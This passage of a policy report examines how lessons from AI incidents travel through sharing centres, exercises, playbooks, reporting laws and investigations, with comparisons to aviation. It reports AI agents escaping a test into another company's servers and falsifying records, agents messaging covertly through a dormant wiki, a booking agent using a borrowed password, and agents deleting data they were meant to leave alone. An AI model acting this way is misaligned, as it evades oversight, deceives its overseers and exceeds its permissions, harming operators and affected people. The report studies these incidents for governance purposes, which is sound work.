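4. Volunteers are often lacking, because the work costs one organisation money while much of the benefit goes to others.
5. So many causes will remain even where all three instruments work well.

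The claim about volunteers is the easiest to dispute. After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its own records and Hugging Face changed its alerts, and no law is known to have forced either to do so. But both companies were repairing their own systems and had good commercial reasons to do it. A vendor that discovers how somebody altered its file has much less reason to explain this to a rival that delivers files in the same way. The argument therefore supports the modest conclusion that causes will often remain unfixed, mostly outside the organisation that had the incident.

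### From detection to verification

Learning from the altered scan model would take six steps. Someone has to detect the incident, as the radiologist did, and report it. Someone then has to investigate how it happened, and may find, perhaps, that the vendor never closed a former employee's account on the server that hospitals download from. The investigators recommend a change, such as digitally signing every model file so that hospitals can confirm who made it and that nobody has changed it since. Vendors and hospitals make the change. Finally, someone verifies that the change works, for example by sending a hospital a harmless altered file to see whether its computers reject it.

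| Step | Sharing centre | Tabletop exercise | Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Helps members search for a known threat | Can show that staff would miss an alarm | May say what to watch for |
| Report | Main purpose, but voluntary | Can rehearse it | Says whom to tell |
| Investigate | Analysts check the report, but may not look for the cause | Finds weaknesses in the plan, not the cause of a real incident | Tells staff to save evidence, and sometimes to analyse it |
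| Recommend | Advises on immediate protection | Improvement plan | Seldom |
| Change | Up to each member | Up to whoever owns the plan | Up to the organisation |
| Verify | No | Only if someone repeats the exercise | Sometimes, before a system restarts |

The October 2026 guidance on control incidents goes further than most playbooks because it tells organisations to analyse the evidence and check an agent's limits before the agent resumes work. This could help the hospital whose booking agent borrowed a password use what it learned to prevent a repeat, but it would not make another hospital remove the passwords from its own shared folders.

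### The argument in research on AI incidents

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that collecting information about AI incidents does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk. They reviewed how regulators and independent projects define, classify, monitor, report and analyse incidents. Their main criticism, however, is of the early steps, where organisations record different facts about different kinds of event, so analysts can't compare the records later. Other dangerous industries systematically watch for near misses, but no widely adopted system does this for AI.

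A study of incidents in cloud services for generative AI found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of them. A company that relied on its monitors alone might have missed many of these incidents or found them later. So the feedback loop can fail at its first step, detection, before a sharing centre has any information to share.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says investigators need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The paper sorts causes into the system's design, the circumstances the agent worked in, and errors in how the agent handled the task. The booking agent's developer may have rewarded it in training for finishing tasks no matter how, the hospital had left a password where the agent could get it, and the agent may have misread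 how much it was allowed to do. Each explanation calls for a change by a different party, and an alert that says only "an agent took a password" does not show which party should act.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to investigate serious incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that no specific rule requires them to report their findings. A provider can therefore learn the cause of an incident without passing it on as feedback to others.

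Some authors want to give the later steps to a body with a reason or a duty to complete them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes insurers, who could use data on losses to set prices, technical findings to improve safety tests, and organisational lessons to decide whom to insure. An insurer that pays for the same kind of accident twice has a financial reason to ask whether the customer fixed the problem. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) instead proposes a government agency that could demand the information it needs to find root causes and require AI providers to follow its recommendations.

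*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more hopeful about reporting. It argues that a system for developers and users to report harmful events promotes continuous learning and lets regulators and industry coordinate their response. This is compatible with Sidhu and colleagues' argument, as long as somebody has the time and authority to act on the reports.

### Three lessons from a hundred incidents

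A feedback loop can lose most incidents before they lead to a recommendation. In an invented example, organisations detect 40 of 100 AI incidents and report 20 of them. Investigators examine 10 of the reported incidents, and 5 of those investigations lead to a recommendation. Sixty per cent of the organisations that could use each recommendation adopt it.

| Step | Share that gets through | What remains of 100 |
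|---|---|---|
| Detect | 40% | 40 |
| Report | 50% | 20 |
| Investigate | 50% | 10 |
| Recommend | 50% | 5 |
| Change | 60% | 3 |

None of these percentages looks disastrous, yet

100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3,

so organisations put to use the lessons of about 3 incidents in 100. If one change in three does not work and nobody checks, the number falls to 2.

A sharing centre that persuaded members to report every incident they detect would double the result, from 3 to 6 lessons per 100 incidents. But if investigators have time for only 1 reported incident in 50, the result is 0.12, and perfect reporting raises it to only 0.24, or about one lesson for every 400 incidents. Examining 1 reported incident in 5 instead would raise the result from 0.12 to 1.2, a gain nine times as large as that from perfect reporting. The fractions multiply, so doubling any of them doubles the result, but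 a step near zero can improve many more times than one that already gets 50 per cent of incidents through, which can double only once.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every incident as having a separate cause. Suppose the 100 incidents have only ten causes, each responsible for ten incidents. Each incident has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a recommendation, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With 60 per cent adoption, the lesson would reach about 24 per cent of the places that need it instead of 3 per cent. Many organisations use the same few models, so shared causes are probably common. Repetition helps much less if companies always hide the same kind of incident, because all ten may then go unreported.

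Serious incidents are also more likely to get through each step, because people notice them and demand an explanation. Three lessons in a hundred could therefore prevent much more than 3 per cent of the harm. The example shows only that a loop can perform poorly without any single step looking broken. It can't show how bad the problem is for AI, because nobody knows the real percentages.

### How aviation follows its lessons to the end

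In American aviation, airlines fly the planes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates them, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI systems in use, describes the separation of these roles as essential, because without it operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

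Some of the reports go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1976 and lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others describe mistakes and hazards in confidence. The FAA asked NASA to act as a third party because it recognised that people would hesitate to trust and use a programme run by the body that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The system now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to the programme's newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. An analyst removes anything that could identify the person reporting. If a report suggests a hazard that needs correcting, the staff alert an organisation with the authority to deal with it. They have sent over 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports.

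NASA does not check whether the reports are true. It passes information to authorities who can investigate and decide whether to act, as NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains. An AI sharing centre could copy the confidentiality and expert screening fairly easily, but would find it harder to copy the authority that receives the alerts and has the power to act on them.

The NTSB's work shows what the rest of the loop involves. On 4 September 2022, a de Havilland seaplane pitched nose-down and hit the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. The NTSB found that a missing lock ring had allowed a part of the tail's control mechanism to unscrew in flight. The manufacturer acted on three of the NTSB's recommendations. Among other changes, it rewrote its maintenance manual so that mechanics replace the ring whenever they repair or dismantle the part, instead of judging whether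 the old one is still good. The NTSB closed the three recommendations on 15 April 2026, after deciding that the changes dealt with the problem. Even this loop is not quite complete, because checking a manual is easier than checking what mechanics do.

The NTSB follows every recommendation until it is closed, which usually takes several years, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. It has issued over 15,800 recommendations since 1967 across all kinds of transport. In 2025 it issued 131, closed 67 as acceptable and closed 9 as unacceptable, counting closures separately for each recipient. In 2003 the NTSB put its long-run success rate at almost 82 per cent.

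More recent aviation figures are lower. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, examined all 187 aviation recommendations issued from 2015 to 2019. This was their status on 31 January 2025:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Closed, acceptable action | 80 |
| Closed, unacceptable action | 29 |
| Closed for other reasons | 9 |
| Still open | 69 |

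Only 43 per cent of the recommendations had ended in acceptable action by then, though many of the open ones may still do so. Among closed recommendations that the NTSB had judged either acceptable or unacceptable, the share was 73 per cent. The closed recommendations had taken an average of 1,381 days, nearly four years, to close, and every open one was more than five years old.

The NTSB can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it can repeat them, and it keeps its correspondence in a public database. It repeated a recommendation that smaller commercial operators have formal safety management systems seven times before closing it in August 2024, after the FAA had issued a rule. It had repeated two related recommendations, on recording and monitoring flight data, five and six times, and both were still open, with responses the NTSB considered unacceptable.

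These figures do not prove that tracking causes compliance. Recipients might have made many of the changes anyway, and there is no matching set of recommendations that the NTSB issued without tracking. But when a recipient refuses, the public record shows who refused, what the NTSB asked them to do and when. No comparable record exists for lessons from AI incidents.

The gaps are larger in other countries. Investigators had released final reports on only about 58 per cent of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, and on about 41 per cent of the fatal ones, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures in Airways' *Commercial airliners*. Some of those investigations were probably still under way.

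### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US also briefly had a national investigator for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in February 2022 to find the causes of major incidents. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the board produced three detailed reports, whose subjects included the Log4Shell software flaw, the criminal group LAPSUS$ and a 2023 attack involving the Microsoft Exchange email system.

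The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, an attack on American telephone and internet companies, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including all 15 board members, in January 2025. Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* cites an internal memo of 20 January from the department's acting secretary, and reports that the department was trying to cut costs. The investigation stopped abruptly, according to heise online's *"Gift" to China*. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the government had appointed new members.

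Telephone companies could still receive warnings about Salt Typhoon from sharing centres and revise their own playbooks, but they lost an investigation that could compare several companies' mistakes and publish the causes. An official could dismiss everyone on the review board with a memo. The NTSB is harder to stop in this way because Congress requires it to be independent.

Even before that, the board was small for its task, producing three reports in just under three years. At that rate, the share of incidents investigated in the example of the hundred incidents would be very close to zero, and no amount of extra reporting could make up for it. The board could only hope to choose cases whose lessons applied widely.

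### What countries have built, and what happens to exercise findings

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares how ready 24 countries are to deal with risks from advanced AI. The organisation, which publishes from Beijing, used public information available by 31 August 2026, before the American guidance on control incidents. For each of 22 indicators, its researchers judged whether a country had "relatively stable arrangements":

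| Area | Share of countries | Roughly how many of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds | 16 |
| Incident response, recovery and review | About 40% | 10 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter | 6 |
| Sharing information and holding exercises across borders | Under 30% | 7 at most |

The comparison doesn't give separate totals for countries that hold AI exercises and countries that publish reviews after real incidents, and its 40 per cent figure can't stand in for either. A country qualifies if it has an emergency plan that covers AI, a record of an exercise or a real response, and one of three other things: coordination between agencies, a review after an incident, or a record of recovery. A country with a plan, a coordination rule and one exercise would therefore qualify without ever having reviewed an incident. The figure for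 joint exercises is more informative, because a country can't qualify without taking part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario. At most seven countries had taken part in one and also had an agreement or joint publication with another country.

The comparison may miss arrangements that governments keep private, but it suggests that countries watch for risks much more than they collect reports of incidents. That fits Sidhu and colleagues' complaint about weak reporting, and it means many governments would have little to investigate even if they set up an investigator.

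Good evidence on whether exercise findings recur when nobody tracks them is hard to find. Comparing an organisation's after-action reports over several years would help, but CISA has not published such reports for its two AI exercises, and AI companies say little about theirs. There is indirect evidence from aviation, where the NTSB has to repeat some recommendations five or more times even though it tracks them publicly. Exercise findings that nobody tracks probably fare no better.

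The European exercises in which officials faced a fictional model called FlowGPT give examples of what would need tracking. Shamir and colleagues' priorities include independent experts who can judge a model's risks without relying on its developer, and a review of how exposed each country's infrastructure is to AI-enabled attacks. Both need a budget and an official in charge. Running the same scenario with the same ministries a year later would quickly show whether anyone had hired the experts or completed the review.

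### A warning can help before anyone learns from it

Supporters of sharing centres can reply that a warning can be useful without a full investigation. The forty hospitals can remove the altered file the same night, even if nobody ever finds out who altered it. In July 2026, OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own tests within two days, long before anybody had fully explained the break-in at Hugging Face. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues also rated sharing highly.

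This objection is right, and it rules out the extreme view that sharing is pointless until someone builds the rest of the loop. But how much it matters depends on the kind of incident, and investigation matters most for those that the first warning can't prevent. Hospitals can search for an altered file, at least until the attacker makes a new version, but a warning about the booking agent gives them much less to do until somebody works out why it took the password and which limits would have stopped it.

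A related objection is that exercises and playbook revisions are themselves feedback. Suppose the night staff find during an exercise that nobody can switch off the scan model. If they appoint a deputy and repeat the exercise in the spring, they have responded to a weakness and tested the change. CISA got the same kind of feedback when it tried out its draft playbook in an exercise.

A hospital that does all this has a working feedback loop for the weaknesses it can see and repair itself. But it can't repair the vendor's download server or retrain the developer's model, and it may not know that another hospital has already solved the same problem. The loop also depends on the hospital staying interested. If a new manager cancels the spring exercise, no outsider is likely to ask what happened to the corrective actions.

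### Speed, and the comparison with aviation

Investigation can get in the way of response. Engineers can't fix an incident while they are explaining it to investigators, and a company may hesitate to change a system while outsiders are examining it. The NTSB deals with part of this problem by making urgent recommendations before it finishes investigating. A midair collision near Washington killed 67 people on 29 January 2025. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the agency issued urgent recommendations in March and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately, but the investigation did not conclude until early 2026. Roggow describes a faster case, in which the NTSB asked the FAA to ban certain passenger harnesses on open-door flights because people could not release them quickly. The FAA imposed the ban three days later.

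Speed is a more serious problem for the ordinary recommendations. If a lesson about an AI model took four years to put into practice, the model would probably have been retired long before then. By the time METR examined the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had already deactivated the model behind most of the agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that many lessons would be out of date before insurers had finished an ordinary cycle of claims and new policies. It recommends that insurers choose specialist AI incident investigators in advance, so that investigations can start sooner.

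Some lessons stay useful longer than others, however. A finding that one version of a model misreads a certain instruction may be useless within months, but findings that agents use any password they can reach, or that nobody was authorised to stop a test, will probably remain useful through many generations of models. A quick investigation should therefore focus mostly on the system around the model, where its findings will last longer.

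The comparison with aviation has critics. Airline crashes are rare and hard to miss. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 12 fatal airliner accidents worldwide in 2025. Airlines also fly a limited number of aircraft types, which engineers understand in great detail. An AI system may fail thousands of times a day without anyone noticing. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to decide when a single AI incident begins and ends, or whether the same failure in many places counts as one incident or many. *Beyond Training* accepts that no older field provides a complete model for governing AI, but describes aviation as the most informative for incident reporting.

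The difference in numbers is smaller than it looks. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, including those of small private planes, and it adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025 across all kinds of transport. The confidential reporting system screens all of the more than 100,000 reports it receives each year and issues alerts about very few. An investigator of AI incidents could similarly screen many reports, look for patterns and study a small number of cases in depth.

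AI also has fewer designs than the number of products suggests. Thousands of booking agents may run on models from a handful of developers, and a developer that changes a model it hosts can reach every agent running on it in a day, whereas airlines have to repair their planes one at a time. AI compares worst on verification. An inspector can see whether a lock ring is in place, but a developer may need thousands of test runs to find out whether an agent has stopped borrowing passwords.

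## How could the lessons of AI incidents be made to reach those who need them?

Four weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) collects incident reports under the state's AI safety law. Jonathan Snow, who works there, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI had told the public about the break-in, but the law had not required it to tell the state.

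Sharing centres, exercises and playbooks leave some steps voluntary. Remedies include a duty to report, independent investigation, shared records of incidents, and reporting by people outside the AI companies.

### What the reporting laws require

California's law, SB 53, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. Its reporting rules, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES need only give the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

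New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but allows 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that an Illinois law with the same 72-hour deadline also takes effect at the beginning of 2027.

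Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines: a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, an update every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

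| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Critical safety incident | Essentially the same definition | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
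| What the recipient must do next | Review the report; send anonymised totals to the Legislature and governor each year | Publish annual reports | No fixed step |

These laws provide for reporting incidents but for little after that. Cal OES may, but need not, pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. That list does not include other developers or sharing centres. The public cannot get the reports through records requests, and the version legislators see may leave out what a company calls a trade secret, according to CalMatters (2025). Cal OES also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, as the legal research institute LawAI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

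### Why the break-in did not count in California

The text of the law, which ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside an evaluation and in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

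The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a catastrophic risk as one that would lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face killed or injured nobody, and no known damage came near that sum. The deception category fits best, because the agents escaped their isolation and METR found that some had falsified parts of their records. But they did this during a test. A lawyer could argue that the test had effectively ended once the agents were inside another company's servers. Even then, someone would have to show that the deception made a catastrophe more likely.

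Legislators chose this threshold in late amendments, which limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, the committee noted. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that New York's original bill could have covered events that had not yet led to harm. The final version follows California's definition. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law does not aim to capture every security problem at an AI company. That is a fair reason to exclude a stolen laptop but a poor one to exclude hundreds of agents attacking another company, because the state presumably wants to hear about such agents before they hurt someone.

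State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill would have covered the break-in. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SB 53 already requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

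Cal OES's first annual report is due on the same day, and it may contain few of the incidents people talked about in 2026. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout had clearly met the threshold. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### What the report to Brussels set in motion

OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, but specialists disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The Commission's non-binding guidelines add cybersecurity breaches. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the break-in probably falls outside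 the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the break-in, but that future incidents may not have to be reported.

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 2 August the AI Office gained the power to enforce its rules on developers, and on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the office had sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Euronews'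 *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

So a regulator that can impose large fines asked follow-up questions. OpenAI's notification may not have prompted them, since the break-ins were already in the news. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also notes that the EU's rules required neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

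OpenAI later reported a second case, in which its agents had passed messages to one another for two months through roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. A Commission spokesman said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the planned remedies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But the Commission does not have to take any enforcement step when it receives a report. The reporting duty also could not have revealed this case, because outside researchers found the wiki before OpenAI or the AI Office did.

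### Three cautions from the developers

The Frontier Model Forum warns that if the trigger for reporting is vague, companies will interpret it differently and their reports will not be comparable. The dispute over the EU's definition supports this warning. The Forum recommends definitions with concrete thresholds or categories of harm, written with input from the companies that must report. But California's definition is fairly concrete and still did not cover the break-in.

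A reporting trigger can be precise without requiring harm to have occurred. For example, a developer might have to report whenever its agent enters a computer system that neither the developer nor the agent's user had permission to enter. This trigger would be about as easy to apply as one based on the number of people injured, and it would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face and those by Anthropic's models. It would not have covered the visa applications, which were submitted through a public form.

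The Forum also cautions against deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause. Current rules mostly avoid this. California asks for a plain description and lets developers amend it, and the EU's code leaves the root cause for the final report. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the EU's separate rules for high-risk systems explicitly allow an incomplete first report, after which the provider must investigate and correct the problem.

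Waiting for a full analysis also has drawbacks. Fischer and Presta report that after one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company took a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

The third caution, that a reporting duty does not create the capacity to respond, is the most convincing. When the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the unit responsible had 36 people, according to The Next Web. The Forum wants authorities to build up staff and procedures to match the number and severity of reports they expect. That is sensible, but companies could use it as a reason to postpone reporting until an authority is ready, and an authority that receives no reports will struggle to get money for staff.

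### Investigations that the company does not control

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, by Zaheed Kara, starts from the voluntary investigations of that summer. They found concrete lessons, but their narrow scope left important questions open. GovAI makes seven recommendations to state and EU policymakers, and the incidents of 2026 suggest what each might have changed:

| Recommendation | Step it would supply | What happened in 2026 |
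|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Report | In May, OpenAI staff saw agents messaging one another, and no outsider heard of it |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Report | The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Investigate | OpenAI set the scope of METR's work |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Detect and investigate | Hugging Face knew that agents were responsible, but not whose |
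| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigate | OpenAI deactivated the main model before METR could test it |
| Pilot legal protection for early, candid reports | Report | Companies chose what to disclose and when |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Recommend, change and verify | No outsider has checked OpenAI's new rules on when staff must escalate |

The last recommendation matters most for feedback because it is the only one that continues after the investigation ends. A developer would have to write down what it will fix, and someone would later check whether it had. Aviation investigators already track their recommendations in a similar way.

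Requiring reports of near misses is the most disputed of the seven. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also includes near misses among the events worth collecting, and describes how data on them can reveal new risks and help authorities judge whether safety measures work. The Frontier Model Forum would leave the reporting of most near misses voluntary.

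The practical difficulty is the number of reports. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 produces a near miss. That makes ten a day, or 3,650 a year. If 12 officials can each read five reports properly in a week, they can handle about 3,100 a year, which is fewer than this one developer would file. But most of those reports would describe the same few problems. If the rule required one report on each new kind of near miss, with a running count of how often it had happened, the developer might file twenty a year. Companies would then have some freedom to decide what counts as "new", so an auditor would have to sample their records to check that they were using that freedom honestly.

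Independent investigation has its own difficulties. Someone has to define which cases are serious enough to investigate, which raises the argument about thresholds again. Few organisations have the skills, and those that do often work with the developers. An investigator with a legal right of entry would still need the company's engineers to explain its systems. Even so, such an investigator could have asked why OpenAI's managers did not know about the message board, a question METR had agreed not to investigate.

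*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examines how to make California's existing law, SB 53, work. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. The report lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also concludes that the state will have to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

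Carnegie's and GovAI's proposals complement each other. If California widened its threshold as GovAI proposes, Cal OES would receive more reports and would need the sorting procedure that Carnegie wants. Without more reports, it would have very little to sort. One of Carnegie's contributors now works at Cal OES, which may help the advice reach the people who need it. Others have joined Anthropic and OpenAI, though Carnegie says they did the work before they moved.

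### What shared records can teach

A public record lets people learn from incidents at organisations they have no contact with. The AI Incident Database, which McGregor founded, added 109 entries between February and April 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts them by type. The largest group was 22 entries on scams and consumer fraud that used faked video or audio. Another seven concerned agents and other software tools that went wrong during ordinary work.

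In four of those seven entries, an agent deleted something it was supposed to leave alone: a company's production database, another organisation's online infrastructure and its backup snapshots, the contents of a user's drive, and a folder with 15 years of family photographs. The agents came from three different companies. Anyone who reads the four entries together can see the value of keeping a backup that the agent cannot reach, even without knowing how the models work, and the hospital could apply that lesson to its booking agent the same day.

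The entries are much less useful for finding causes. Most come from news stories, and a journalist rarely sees the agent's instructions or its logs. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the database with a similar one and found that neither recorded enough detail to establish causes or severity. The two had only six data fields in common.

A database that relies on the press also cannot show how common something is. By May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents, and American and European newspapers were the leading sources. Atherton, one of the four, spent part of early 2026 searching Balkan and other southeastern European news, and the database then gained a series of entries on fake medical advertisements from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Many of the advertisements were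 a year or more old, so a reader who took the entries as a trend might wrongly think the region had suffered a sudden wave of fraud.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that tracks AI incidents as they come to light. When Agarwal and Nene wrote, it did not accept submissions from the public. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the monitor's count rose by almost 50 per cent between April and October 2025. This may be because AI systems failed more often or because journalists became more interested in the failures. The monitor is good for seeing which kinds of harm are getting attention in many countries, but it will not include a near miss that a company kept to itself.

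The Future Society, a non-profit, has proposed a US national database that would collect reports directly from companies. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and could choose to report near misses and operational failures. Caroline Jeanmarie, who directs the non-profit's US work, told Bloomberg Government that companies could look for a root cause when they saw several similar incidents.

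Such a database could hold the technical facts that news stories lack. To measure safety, it would also need to record how much people use each system. Suppose it held ten incidents for a booking agent that had completed ten million tasks, and two for another that had completed one million. The first agent would have more incidents in total but half as many per task. McGregor makes the same point about flying, which customers trust partly because the government can state the risk per mile.

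Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects that sweeping reporting requirements would burden companies and might produce little useful information. He would concentrate on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also expects the reports to invite lawsuits, whereas Jeanmarie argues that a company which took part and made improvements would have evidence that it had taken care. Thierer is right that many vague reports would teach little, but his objection applies mainly to broader schemes than the Future Society's, which would make reporting compulsory only for the gravest incidents. Voluntary reporting is the harder problem, since companies have been slow to contribute to the existing database.

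### Reports from people outside the developers

The reporting laws rely on the developer to report incidents, but a developer sometimes can't see what its model is doing. If it releases the weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, cite a June 2026 experiment by University of Toronto researchers. It showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from one device to the next. The developer of such a model might learn about an attack only from news reports.

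Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole chain of organisations that build, adapt and use an AI system. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, which tools it can use and where people use it, rather than by the computing power used to train it. Reporting would then cover the hospital's booking agent, even though its small vendor is not a frontier developer. They also recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, common standards for reporting and analysing incidents, and strict conflict-of-interest rules.

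This would mainly improve detection. The German wiki is good evidence for this, since outsiders found what the responsible company had missed. But people who are not developers still have few places to send a report. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found only two organisations actively collecting reports of AI incidents from the public, and it proposed combining compulsory, voluntary and citizen reporting. California's portal accepts reports from anyone, but only about critical safety incidents, and Cal OES may choose whether to review them.

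An outsider usually sees only the effect of an incident. A patient whose appointment was moved cannot tell whether an AI agent, a receptionist or a thief moved it. Rivals might also file complaints about one another, which is one reason for the rules on conflicts of interest. A public form also attracts false reports, and some may come from AI agents, as the Philadelphia police discovered. Reports from the public are therefore best used as a reason to check the developer's or operator's records, and somebody needs the authority to ask for those records.

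### From a report to an alert, an exercise and a playbook

Suppose California widens its reporting threshold in 2027 to cover agents that enter systems without permission. The developer of the model behind the hospital's booking agent finds that its agents have used borrowed passwords to enter neighbouring systems at several customers, and reports this to Cal OES within 15 days. Three groups could use the report, but each needs different facts at a different time.

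A sharing centre needs to know within days what the agents did and how to block them, but it can learn the cause later. The law lets Cal OES pass reports to the federal government, so it could remove the company's secrets and send the rest to CISA, which could alert Health-ISAC. Cal OES might be able to warn MS-ISAC directly, since the state cybersecurity centre that hosts the reporting portal also provides free MS-ISAC membership to California's public bodies, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But SB 53 does not name sharing centres as recipients, so Cal OES's lawyers would have to decide whether it may send them even an anonymous warning. A small amendment could add sharing centres to the list.

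Exercise planners need a timeline of what staff saw, what they thought it meant and when they found out they were wrong. Planners can then give players the same misleading facts in the same order. Cal OES's annual totals will not help them, because a count such as "three incidents of lost control" leaves out the sequence of events. Somebody at Cal OES or a sharing centre would have to write up the case without names, as the aviation reporting system does with its most instructive reports. A planner at Health-ISAC could turn that account into a two-hour exercise for the hospitals.

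Playbook authors need to know the cause and have some evidence of which remedy worked, so they must wait for the investigation. The final report under the EU's code would suit them if the AI Office published a version of it. NIST and CISA could use it to revise their general guidance. The hospital's security officer would make the local changes, such as a rule that staff must search shared folders for passwords before they connect any agent.

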